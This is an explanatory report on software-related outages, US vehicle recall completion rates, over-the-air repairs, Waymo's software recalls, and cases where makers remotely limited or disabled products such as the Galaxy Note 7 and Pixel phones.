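| Microsoft 365 | A defect from a July update, triggered by heavy load | Not a recent one |
| FAA | New network equipment in Arkansas | No |
| Chase and United Airlines | A "technical issue" at each | Unclear |

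The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. The link to PHP comes from Clayton and several other sources who spoke to CBS News for *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

The FAA's outage did the most visible damage but fits the claim least well. Silverman's *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported that a contractor was replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a remote site because the telecommunications provider required it. A router then flooded the network with data. Later accounts added details but did not mention a security patch. Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) attributed the flood to incompatible routers. Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported that the head of the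 FAA told Congress a faulty fibre line had also contributed.

The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, defended the FAA's risk assessments by pointing out that crews had done similar work thousands of times without incident. He said the agency would still have to reconsider when it does such work. CrowdStrike had been reassured in the same way by its four earlier releases. Afterwards, the FAA switched off broadcasting on 69 routers as a precaution, which is much easier than repairing them after they have flooded a network.

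The evidence better supports a broader claim, that changes to working systems cause outages. Lichtenberg notes that most of the November failures happened while someone was changing or fixing something. But that was also true of the S3 outage in 2017 and the CrowdStrike crash in 2024, so it is little evidence that AI-found bugs caused the November failures.

There are more bugs to patch. By one count, 89,849 vulnerabilities were published in the first ten months of 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The records do not show which ones AI found, and the number that need urgent patching has not grown much. More patches mean more chances for a mistake. It is less clear whether each patch also has to go out faster, although the PHP patches evidently did.

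Officials widened their explanation at a congressional hearing on 18 November, citing ageing infrastructure and upgrades as well as AI and patching (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). A few days later, Clayton predicted more outages as companies and agencies replace old systems (The Jerusalem Post, *Chief of US intelligence, Jay Clayton, predicts more tech outages*). That explanation fits the FAA's failure much better than patching does.

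The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wants companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect. Advance notice could help agencies prepare for an outage at a supplier they depend on. It would probably not have prevented Microsoft's outage, because the July update had passed its tests and run for months without trouble.

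## How many recalled products are ever fixed when owners must act?

Owners in the United States get about two-thirds of recalled vehicles repaired within a little over a year of the repair becoming available. A car with a dangerous airbag usually drives normally, so its owner feels less urgency than CrowdStrike's customers did.

### How a US recall works

A recall begins when a carmaker or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) lists what the maker must then do:

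1. It files a report with NHTSA identifying the vehicles, the problem and the planned remedy.
2. It writes to owners by first-class mail within 60 days. If the repair isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and writes again when it is.
3. It offers the repair free of charge, usually at a dealership.
4. It reports the number of repaired vehicles to NHTSA every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

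Federal law does not require owners to have a recalled vehicle repaired, according to *Vehicle Safety*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (GAO, 2024). Dealers may sell a used car without making the recall repair, but not a new one.

### What the completion rate leaves out

NHTSA calculates the rate like this:

*completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unreachable)*

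A vehicle counts as repaired if a dealer inspects it and finds no defect. To compare recalls fairly, NHTSA normally uses each recall's fifth quarterly report, so its averages leave out later repairs.

Excluding vehicles that makers class as unreachable can noticeably raise the repair rate. In one small Toyota recall, NHTSA's records (2026) show that 1,389 of 1,716 vehicles, or 81%, had been repaired after six quarters. Toyota classed another 135 as unreachable, and excluding them raises the rate to about 88%. It makes sense to exclude scrapped cars, since nobody drives them any more. But makers also count a car as unreachable when the letter to its owner comes back undelivered, and somebody may still be driving that car. NHTSA cannot independently verify the makers' figures.

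The latest average completion rate for vehicle recalls is 73.4%, for those begun in 2024, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That is the highest since at least 2014, but the average has fluctuated over that time, with a low of 61.5%. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports 65.8% for 2012 to 2022 when each recall is weighted by its number of vehicles. Vehicles have much higher rates than child seats and tyres, mainly because makers can use state registration records to find vehicle owners.

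### Old cars, late parts and perceived danger

Age makes the largest difference. For recalls begun between 2018 and 2022, NHTSA found these rates:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

Carmakers do not report repairs by model year, so NHTSA had to sort whole recalls by their oldest vehicle. The bottom row therefore includes some fairly new cars, so the true rate for ten-year-old cars is probably even lower. New cars go back to the dealership for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer knows who bought them, while older cars change hands and go to independent garages.

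Completion rates are also lower when parts are late. The rate is about 67% when the maker can offer a repair within 60 days, and about 45% when owners wait more than a year. From 2021 to 2025, 79% of recalls had a remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. The largest recalls tend to have the longest waits, presumably because a supplier needs time to make millions of parts.

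The effect of severity is harder to measure because NHTSA does not grade recalls by danger. GAO found that owners are more likely to act on defects they consider dangerous, such as fuel-system faults, than on faulty seats. NHTSA tried to capture severity by searching recall descriptions for words such as "crash", "fire" and "death". None of these words ranked among the three best predictors, which were vehicle age, the manufacturer and the delay before a repair was available. But the word search is crude, since even a recall for a wrong tyre-pressure label can mention crashes. NHTSA's model also leaves a good deal unexplained, as it came within ten percentage points of the actual repair rate for only 61% of recalls.

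### Where the curve flattens

In 2025, Mazda recalled 171,412 vehicles because their airbags might not deploy in a crash. Repairs followed the usual pattern. The table uses quarterly reports from NHTSA (2026). Its last column takes the vehicles still unrepaired at the start of each quarter and gives the share that Mazda repaired during that quarter.

| Quarter | Total repaired | Share of all recalled | Share of the remainder repaired |
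|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 98,285 | 57% | 57% |
| October–December 2025 | 128,068 | 75% | 41% |
| January–March 2026 | 138,548 | 81% | 24% |
| April–June 2026 | 143,852 | 84% | 16% |

The last column falls because the willing and easily reached owners come in first, leaving those who are harder to find or persuade. It would stay level if all owners were equally likely to respond. If each quarter's repairs kept halving, the total would approach 87% and more than 22,000 cars would never be fixed. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) reports similar figures from the recall-data company Recall Masters, with long-term completion stalling between 75% and 87%.

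Software that owners must patch themselves follows a similar curve, but faster. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) reports scans of the million most popular websites and estimates that between 24% and 55% of those offering encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Two days after the flaw was announced, 11% still were. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable almost two months after the announcement, although the patch was free and owners could get it without travelling.

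A serious flaw in Log4j, a component that records events inside many other programs, became public in December 2021. The security company Tenable, using more than 500 million tests, found that the share of vulnerable systems fell from 10% that month to 2.5% in October 2022, but 72% of organisations still had some exposure. Fixed systems can also become vulnerable again, whereas a recalled car rarely gets its old airbag back. Of the systems still vulnerable, 29% had been fully fixed before, and the flaw can return when someone installs a program containing an old copy of Log4j.

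### Why owners do not act

Many owners never hear about the recall. NHTSA reports that in older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. At that rate, a mailing list that isn't updated would be correct for only 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of those vehicles after two years. One manufacturer found that about 45% of its owners with open recalls might not be receiving its letters. NHTSA also noted that when two other manufacturers found a new address for a vehicle, 73% of the time it was because the vehicle had a new owner, not because the same owner had moved.

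Owners who do get the letter may not understand or believe it. In interviews about exploding airbags, many owners thought that the airbag might only fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would protect them. Others took the letter for a scam or a sales pitch. They saw nothing wrong with the car that might change their minds, because a defective airbag inflator has no symptoms until a crash.

A free repair still takes time. About 40% of owners in a 2018 survey gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting one, and the result was similar in a more recent survey. An owner may have to take a day off work or manage without the family's only car, and some people expect the dealer to try to sell them other repairs while they wait.

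Some copies go unfixed because nobody knows about them. A company can patch every program on its list and miss a vulnerable copy of Log4j inside a product it bought from someone else. Carmakers have a milder version of this problem, because they know how many cars they built but not which ones owners have exported or destroyed without paperwork.

### Takata after more than a decade

No recall has received more effort than that of airbags made by the supplier Takata. Their inflators contain ammonium nitrate, which heat and humidity can break down over the years. A degraded inflator can explode when the airbag deploys and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026 reports 28 confirmed deaths in the United States and at least 400 injuries.

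There were initially too few replacement parts, so in November 2015 NHTSA set up a programme that sent them to the riskiest vehicles first. By the end of 2017, none of the 12 manufacturers with cars in the top three priority groups had met the deadline to repair them all, according to NHTSA's history of the recall. The table combines that history with counts from Insurance Journal's *Only a Third of U.S. Vehicles with Defective Takata Air Bags Repaired* (2017), the Las Vegas Review-Journal, Axios (2020) and Consumer Reports.

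| Date | Inflators recalled so far | Still outstanding | Share outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 43 million | 25 million | 58% |
| End of 2018 | 50 million | 16.7 million | 33% |
| January 2020 | 56 million | 15.9 million | 28% |
| 2026 | 67 million | About 6 million | 9% |

Carmakers fixed more than 7 million airbags in 2019, but the number still awaiting repair barely changed because Takata added about 6 million inflators to the recall.

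Carfax, which compiles vehicle histories, counts cars instead of inflators. Its count of unrepaired vehicles fell from 5.7 million in April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025) to 4.8 million in July 2026. Some of the roughly 900,000 cars that dropped out of the count had reached the end of their lives without getting new airbags, as CarDealershipGuy News points out. Scrapping a car removes the danger, but it is little evidence of how well the recall is working.

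The cars still unrepaired are also the most dangerous, because older inflators are more likely to explode. By 2020 the average unrepaired vehicle was already a 2007 model. A harm estimate that treats every unrepaired car as equally dangerous would understate the risk from these last few million.

Carmakers are still adding to the number of vehicles that need repair. Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026) reports that Honda recalled 810,592 US vehicles and Toyota 314,029 in November 2026. Their inflators contain a drying agent meant to keep the propellant from breaking down, but Honda's monitoring found that the propellant was breaking down in some of them anyway. Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* says Honda will start sending interim letters on 18 December.

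### What gets more owners to act

Owners seem much more likely to get a recall repair when someone other than the manufacturer contacts them. NHTSA reports that letters from state motor vehicle departments have produced repair rates two to three times as high as manufacturers' notices alone. When a Virginia toll operator helped email about 37,000 account holders, the completion rate was eight to ten times higher than with other methods. Owners may trust these senders more, and toll operators need current contact details for billing.

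These multiples can amount to small gains if the starting rate was low. If 1% of owners would otherwise have had the repair in a given month, an increase of 300% brings that to 4%. Four states that received federal grants notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million repairs done during the programmes, about one for every five recalls. Some of those owners would have gone to the dealer anyway. NHTSA acknowledges a lack of peer-reviewed research that could establish what causes owners to act.

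The Heartbleed researchers tested the effect of notices by emailing the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines, starting with a randomly chosen half. By the time they emailed the second group, 39.5% of the first had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. So a notice can raise patching by nearly half and still leave most recipients unpatched, at least in the short run.

Making the repair easier helps when owners know about the recall but have put it off. Technicians can replace an airbag in the owner's driveway, and one manufacturer told GAO that its mobile team did 31% of its monthly repairs. Carmakers can also repair cars while nobody is using them. One worked with an auction house and repaired about 90% of the cars with open recalls that passed through it.

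The evidence for "do not drive" warnings is weaker. FCA, the maker of Chrysler and Jeep vehicles, issued one in February 2026 for its last 225,000 or so cars with unrepaired Takata recalls, after replacing more than 6.6 million inflators. Such a warning works only if the owner receives it and can manage without the car. NHTSA has reported a death in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under one. When NHTSA tested predictors of recall completion, consumer advisories were not among the top three. The test isn't quite fair to these warnings, because makers reserve them for the most serious cases, which often involve old cars.

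Australia achieved the highest completion rate on record, 99.9%, by refusing to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked officials in 56 US states and territories to require the repair before they renew a registration, pass a car at inspection or transfer its ownership (EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*). NHTSA has reservations about such rules because owners of older cars tend to have lower incomes, and a household that cannot get to a dealer could lose the legal use of its only car.

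## Do over-the-air updates solve the recall problem?

Over-the-air updates remove most of the delay that owners cause. Someone who would never take the car to a dealer for a recall may let it install new software overnight. But an update can't replace a badly made part, and the maker still has to write a working fix before sending it.

Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) dates the first widely recognised wireless recall repair to 2014, when Tesla corrected voltage fluctuations that could lead to fires. According to GAO, most recalls still require a trip to a dealership, though NHTSA officials see a growing number that software can fix remotely.

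### How a car replaces its own software

Designs differ between makers, but a careful update usually goes like this:

1. The maker builds the new version for particular models and parts, then signs the package with a secret key. The signature lets the car confirm that the package came from the maker and that nobody has altered it.
2. The car downloads the package over a mobile network or Wi-Fi and checks the signature.
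3. The car copies the new version into a second storage slot while the old version keeps running from the first.
4. The owner agrees to the installation or picks a time for it, unless the car installs updates automatically. The car normally has to be parked with enough charge in its battery.
5. The car restarts from the second slot and tests itself. If the new version fails to start properly, the car goes back to the old one.

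The second slot protects against an update that stops the computer from starting, the failure that forced CrowdStrike's customers to repair machines by hand. But a car contains dozens of small computers, and some have room for only one version of their software. If an installation fails halfway on one of those, a technician may have to reprogram it.

The signature shows who made the software but doesn't show that it works. The self-test catches only the faults it was designed to detect, and it runs while the car is parked, so it can miss faults that appear only during driving.

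### Tesla's wireless and workshop recalls

Official figures on wireless repairs are scarce. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) considered 13 possible predictors of completion, but not whether the repair was wireless. NHTSA does classify recalls with wireless remedies as high-risk, along with those involving airbags or school buses.

A comparison within one company is more useful. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives the completion rate after eight quarterly reports for each recall that reached that point in 2025. The table shows the nine largest Tesla recalls on the list.

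| Fault | Vehicles recalled | Repair | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows that might not reverse when they pinch someone | 1,096,762 | Wireless | 99.3% |
| Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system | 362,758 | Wireless | 96.5% |
| Tail lights | 321,628 | Wireless | 98.3% |
| Low brake fluid warning | 54,676 | Wireless | 99.1% |
| Passenger airbag control | 29,348 | Wireless | 99.7% |
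| Seat belt connections | 15,869 | Workshop | 87.4% |
| Rear seat bolts | 3,470 | Workshop | 74.3% |
| Camera alignment | 1,337 | Workshop | 88.7% |
| Suspension fasteners | 422 | Workshop | 69.4% |

NHTSA's list doesn't record how Tesla made each repair, so the grouping is inferred from the faults. A loose bolt, for example, needs a physical repair because an over-the-air update can't tighten it.

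Across all the vehicles recalled, wireless recalls repaired 98.6% and workshop recalls 85%, so the share left unrepaired was about a tenth as large with wireless repair. NHTSA warns against comparing recalls, because parts shortages and delays affect some of them. However, avoiding those delays is one of the advantages of wireless repair. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the workshop recalls were much smaller and involved different cars.

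Tesla is also a favourable case, because it built its cars to receive updates and most of them are fairly new. Its completion rate for workshop recalls, 85%, is close to the 84% that NHTSA found for recalls of cars up to three years old from all makers, so wireless repair could raise it by only about 15 percentage points. Old cars have much more room for improvement because their completion rates are the lowest, but they are also the least likely to have a working connection.

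### Why the last few cars stay unrepaired

Even with 98.6% of repairs completed, up to 26,000 remain outstanding across those five recalls. Some cars sit in underground garages or places with no mobile signal, and others are in storage with flat batteries. Owners can also keep postponing the installation, perhaps because an earlier update moved a familiar button or made the car unusable for an hour.

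Cars can lose their data connection as they age. US mobile carriers shut down their 3G networks in 2022, which cut off cars whose modems couldn't use newer networks. A car may also have too little memory for the new version, or the maker may no longer test updates on its model. In any of these cases, the repair requires an ordinary recall, with a letter and a workshop visit.

Many faults also have no software fix. For example, a technician has to replace a Takata airbag inflator if its propellant has degraded.

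Once delivery is fast, the time needed to write the repair matters more. In the earlier example of a slow repair, each copy was exposed for about 141 days on average in the first year. If a wireless update instead reaches 98.6% of cars, half of them within a week, average exposure falls to about 16 days. But if engineers need 60 days to write the update, the average rises to about 75 days, most of them before the update is ready to download.

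### Updates that broke cars

In November 2023, the electric-car maker Rivian sent owners an update that disabled the infotainment system, which runs the screens. Its head of software, Wassym Bensaid, said on Reddit that someone had sent out the wrong build, with the wrong security certificates. Restarting the car did not help. The update reportedly affected about 3% of Rivian's vehicles, and most of those could still be driven. Rivian cancelled the rollout, which protected the cars that had not yet installed the update, but Bensaid warned that some of the cars that had installed it might need a physical repair.

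Jeep's failure was more dangerous. On 10 October 2025, Jeep released an update for the infotainment system of its plug-in hybrids. According to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, some cars lost power while being driven soon after their owners installed it, and some were towed to dealerships.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), Jeep's maker, FCA, traces the fault to incomplete communication between the computer that handles the car's wireless connection and the one that controls the hybrid drive. This could make the drive computer reset, cutting power without warning. A test on a parked car might well have missed the fault.

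The recall covered 24,238 Wranglers from the 2023 to 2025 model years. FCA used its update records to identify them, which is more precise than recalling every car built between two dates. As of 15 October, FCA knew of no crashes or injuries.

FCA's safety staff opened an investigation on Tuesday 14 October. That same day, NHTSA called to say it had received more than 200 complaints. FCA's own records of the problem, including customer calls and field reports, went back to the previous Friday. The company could send software to thousands of cars at once, but apparently nobody had connected those early reports quickly enough to warn owners over the weekend.

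FCA contained the fault by updating what it calls the "backend policy", presumably a setting on its own servers. It says in its filing that this prevented further loss of power but does not explain how. FCA was still developing the permanent repair when it mailed interim letters to owners on 20 November, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025).

So in both cases the maker could stop the spread of the damage much more quickly than it could repair the affected cars. Releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, would limit the damage further if the maker waits long enough between stages for people to drive the updated cars.

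### Waymo can take its own cars off the freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, runs thousands of robotaxis and owns all of them. Each car carries its own copy of the driving software, so every car with the same version has the same defects. But Waymo can install a repair without asking anyone, and it can change where the cars go.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows how containment and repair then proceeded separately:

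- On 19 May, one day after the incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes.
- On 8 June its safety board decided on a recall.
- On 16 June it began installing new software, and on 25 June it began returning cars to freeways.
- By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the software.

Waymo began sending out the repair 28 days after the restriction, and the repair then took 13 days to reach the whole fleet. Waymo kept its cars away from the danger in the meantime. The company had no owners to notify, and it filed its report on 2 July, after the work had finished. Some riders waited longer for freeway service. On 30 July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

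Waymo could give up freeway trips and keep carrying passengers on city streets. A maker of privately owned cars usually can't do this, because it can advise people not to drive but doesn't choose their routes. FCA's server change worked only because the fault happened to depend on something the company still controlled.

Waymo has used similar restrictions for other faults. After its cars had problems with flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all 3,791 affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026, while Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

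### When every car has the repair and the fault returns

A recall's completion rate counts a remedy whether or not it works. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected cars already had the new software when Waymo filed, so by this measure the recall was complete on its first day.

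But NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of the cars to determine whether that update failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The freeway problem also came back. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, but Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that an update on 6 November was supposed to make the cars encounter such lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

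These incidents may not all have had the same cause as those in May. Still, a fault like this is harder to remove than CrowdStrike's, which one simple check fixed. Road crews can close a lane in countless ways, so a car that passes every test may still fail at an arrangement of cones that the tests didn't include.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an imminent hazard. The order applied only in California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

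Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

| Recall | Containment | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Police and emergency workers directing traffic by hand | None reported | Complete on 6 November, before Waymo filed |
| Closed freeway lanes | Nationwide pause in freeway rides | Still in development on 30 November |

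The recall over hand signals followed a collision involving a Waymo car. The car had obeyed an officer, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

Waymo was slower to contain the fault in the autumn than in May. It could still stop freeway driving throughout October, but it paused it nationwide only after 11 incidents and California's ban. Perhaps eight incidents over five weeks looked less alarming than seven in one day. Waymo also loses business when it stops freeway rides, so it has a reason to try a smaller change first, as it did on 6 November.

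## Can a maker switch off or weaken products already sold?

Waymo could keep its cars off freeways because it owned them. A maker can sometimes also restrict products that other people own, if they still connect to something the maker or its partners control. This is most useful when software can't repair the fault. For example, an update can stop a badly made battery from charging.

### Four methods

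Makers can switch off or weaken products they have already sold by changing the firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's hardware, or by working through something else the product relies on.

| Method | What the maker does | What the device must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forced firmware | Sends an update that removes or limits a function | Switch on, connect, accept the maker's signature and install the update |
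| Revoked certificate or licence | Cancels a digital permission | Check the permission and stop if it is no longer valid |
| Network blocking | Gets a phone carrier to refuse the device's calls or data | Identify itself correctly to the network |
| Server-side refusal | Stops answering the device's requests | Need the server for the function in question |

A firmware limit still applies when the device is offline, as long as the owner can't reinstall the old version. Network blocking depends least on the device, because the carrier enforces it. But a blocked phone can still charge, so its battery can still catch fire. Server-side refusal has the same weakness, since it doesn't affect anything the device can do on its own.

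If a licence stays valid until the device receives notice that the maker has revoked it, the owner can keep the product working by disconnecting it. A licence that expires every 30 days unless the maker renews it prevents this, because a disconnected product stops working once its current licence runs out.

### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung launched the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and some batteries soon caught fire. On 15 September, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 1 million phones. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016) lists 92 reports of overheating and offers owners a refund or a replacement, including a new Note 7 with a different battery.

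Some of the replacements also overheated. On 13 October the recall grew to all of the roughly 1.9 million Note 7s in the United States, according to CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016). There were now 96 reports of overheating, 23 of them new. The total was only four higher than in September, so Samsung had presumably discounted some of the earlier reports.

Samsung had already tried asking owners to accept a limit on battery charge. *Samsung limits Note 7 battery* (DW, 2016) reports that the company ran half-page newspaper adverts on 14 September urging South Korean owners to install an update that capped the charge at 60%. Samsung announced the same cap in the United States on 4 November (Weiss, 2016). The US update also displayed a reminder whenever an owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen.

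On 9 December, Samsung (2016) announced that an update starting on 19 December would stop US phones from charging at all and from working as mobile devices. The table shows how many phones had not been returned at each stage, based on a total of 1.9 million.

| Date | Share of US phones returned | Still missing | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | Nearly 85% | About 285,000 | 60% cap announced |
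| 9 December 2016 | Over 93% | About 133,000 | Full shutdown announced |
| 24 January 2017 | 97% | About 57,000 | Full shutdown sent out |

Verizon, the largest US carrier, at first refused to send the shutdown update, citing the "added risk" to owners who had no other device (Fortune, 2016). A week later, Verizon (2016) agreed to send it on 5 January 2017. It delayed the update until then so that customers travelling over the holidays could still reach family and emergency services.

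Even then, some customers avoided the update. Pressman (2017) reported in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* that Verizon would send all these customers' outgoing calls, except those to 911, to its customer service. Verizon also said it might charge them the full price of the phone, because they had already received refunds.

Samsung imposed milder limits in some countries. In the UK, it capped charging at 30% (MacRumors, *Samsung to Cap Note7 Battery Charging at 30% in UK*, 2016). In Australia and Canada, it blocked both charging and access to mobile networks, but in South Korea it capped charging at 15% in January 2017 (Lee, *Samsung tightens Note 7 battery restrictions here*, 2017). After retrieving almost 97% of the phones there, it stopped the rest from charging too. SamMobile said those phones would then work only while plugged into the wall.

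In *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, Kaye (2017) contrasted the 97% US response to Samsung's phone recall with the "frustratingly and dangerously low" response to many other recalls. Worldwide, owners had returned more than 96% of 3 million phones by 23 January 2017, according to Samsung's *Our safety promise*. Up to 120,000 phones had not been returned.

It is hard to tell how much the updates contributed. Most owners had returned their phones before Samsung capped charging at 60% in the United States, and Samsung was also offering refunds and up to $100 extra. Owners returned about 53% of the remaining US phones in the five weeks after the cap, and about 57% of those still unreturned in the next six and a half weeks. The full shutdown therefore didn't visibly speed up returns, but it may have prevented a slowdown like the one in repairs during Mazda's airbag recall.

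The return rate also understates the benefit, because a phone that can't charge is much less dangerous even if its owner never sends it back.

### Google's Pixel batteries

In 2025 Google weakened the batteries of two older phone models but let people keep using the phones. Only some phones of each model had the affected batteries.

| | Pixel 4a | Pixel 6a |
|---|---|---|
| Update began | 8 January 2025 | 8 July 2025 |
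| Google's stated reason | More stable battery performance | Risk of overheating |
| When the limit starts | When the phone installs the update | After 400 charge cycles |
| Main compensation options | Free battery, $50, or $100 off a new Pixel | Free battery, $100, or $150 in store credit |
| Offer ended | 8 January 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| UK regulator's risk level | Low | Medium |

Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* (2025) and *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) give the dates and reasons. Android Authority (2025) and TechRadar's *Got a Pixel 6a?* report the payments.

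The Pixel 4a update lowered the battery's maximum voltage from 4.45 to 3.95 volts. Because the phone can use the battery only above 3.3 volts, this shrank the usable range from 1.15 volts to 0.65. Android Authority's *There is even more to the Google Pixel 4a's horrific battery update* (2025) calculated from the phone's charging curve that affected phones lost about 44% of their capacity. The update also halved the maximum charging speed. Google removed the phone's earlier software from its website, which made it harder for owners to reverse the update.

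Pixel 4a owners waited two months to learn the real reason for the battery update. 9to5Google's *Pixel 4a battery update was due to overheating risk* (2025) reported that an Australian recall notice of 7 March 2025 attributed the update to overheating. By then many owners were angry with Google for ruining a phone that seemed to work well. With the Pixel 6a, Google gave the safety reason from the start.

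Regulators in Australia and the UK listed the updates as the corrective action. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, told Pixel 6a owners they did not need to return their phones, although overheating had caused serious burns. In November 2025, the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards found in its *Product Safety Report* (2025) that the Pixel 4a posed a fire risk in normal use and failed the country's electrical safety regulations. It reached the same conclusion about the Pixel 6a.

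It is less certain whether the limits prevent fires. Android Authority's *A fifth Pixel 6a just caught fire* (2025) covers a Reddit user's report that a Pixel 6a burned beside their bed on 26 July, after they had installed the update. This is only one person's account, and the phone may not have reached the 400 cycles at which the limits start.

The 400-cycle rule exempts newer batteries, but it can also delay the limit until after the one-year compensation offer has ended. Someone who bought a Pixel 6a in March 2024 and used one full charge cycle every three days would reach the limit in mid-2027, about a year after the offer ended. Google let such owners claim before 400 cycles, but suggested that anyone who wanted a new battery wait until then. Owners may still have rights under their local consumer law.

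### Kindle books and the Revolv hub

Makers have also used this power when nobody was in danger. In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers and refunded the price. *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* (Italie, 2009) reports that a third party had put the books on sale without holding the rights. Amazon's emails to customers had implied that the publisher chose to withdraw them.

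Justin Gawronski, a Michigan student, had been making notes on *1984* for a summer assignment. The notes became useless because they referred to passages in a book that was no longer there. He sued, and Amazon settled in September 2009. As TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) shows, Amazon agreed not to delete or change works on Kindles bought and used in the United States, except in these cases:

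- the user agrees;
- the user asks for a refund or doesn't pay;
- a court or regulator orders it;
- it is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network.

A rule like this would have allowed Samsung's and Google's updates, but would have required a court order for the original deletion of the Orwell books.

People who bought Revolv's $300 hub lost the use of the whole device. The hub controlled lights, locks and other household equipment, and came with a "lifetime subscription". Nest, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, bought Revolv in 2014. In February 2016 Nest announced that the hub and its app would stop working on 15 May. In an explanation reproduced by The Next Web, Revolv's founders said they wanted to put their resources into Nest's newer system.

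Arlo Gilbert, a customer, complained in a post that his security lights would no longer react to motion (quoted in Pixel Envy, *Alphabet's Nest to Brick Revolv Products*). Nest had given 75 days' notice of the shutdown and at first offered to discuss compensation case by case (Fortune, 2016). After the complaints spread, it offered full refunds, according to *FTC's Revolv investigation*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated and closed the case in July. According to its closing letter, the shutdown actually happened on 19 June, five weeks later than Nest had announced (Engle, 2016).

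### When is it justified?

Remote disablement has the advantage of reaching products whose owners ignore notices. It can also be quick, which matters when replacement parts are scarce, and limiting a product only partly can leave it usable in the meantime.

One objection is that owners never agreed to let makers switch off or weaken their products. The plaintiffs in the Kindle lawsuit claimed that Amazon had not told customers it could delete their books, according to *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). A clause in the terms of sale would answer that claim in law, but few buyers would read it. Asking each owner for permission is fairer, but it gives up the main advantage of acting remotely, because people who ignore recall letters can also ignore an on-screen prompt.

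A related objection is that the product belongs to the buyer. Gawronski said in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009) that he didn't "really own" a Kindle book when he bought one. In ABA Journal's *'Big Brother' Amazon Deleted Orwell E-Books, Some Say; Lawyer Threatens Suit*, Jay Edelson, a lawyer for Kindle users, compared the deletion to climbing through a customer's window to take back a book and leaving the money. The objection is persuasive for books but much weaker for a phone that could set fire to a shared house or an aeroplane, because the owner isn't the only person at risk.

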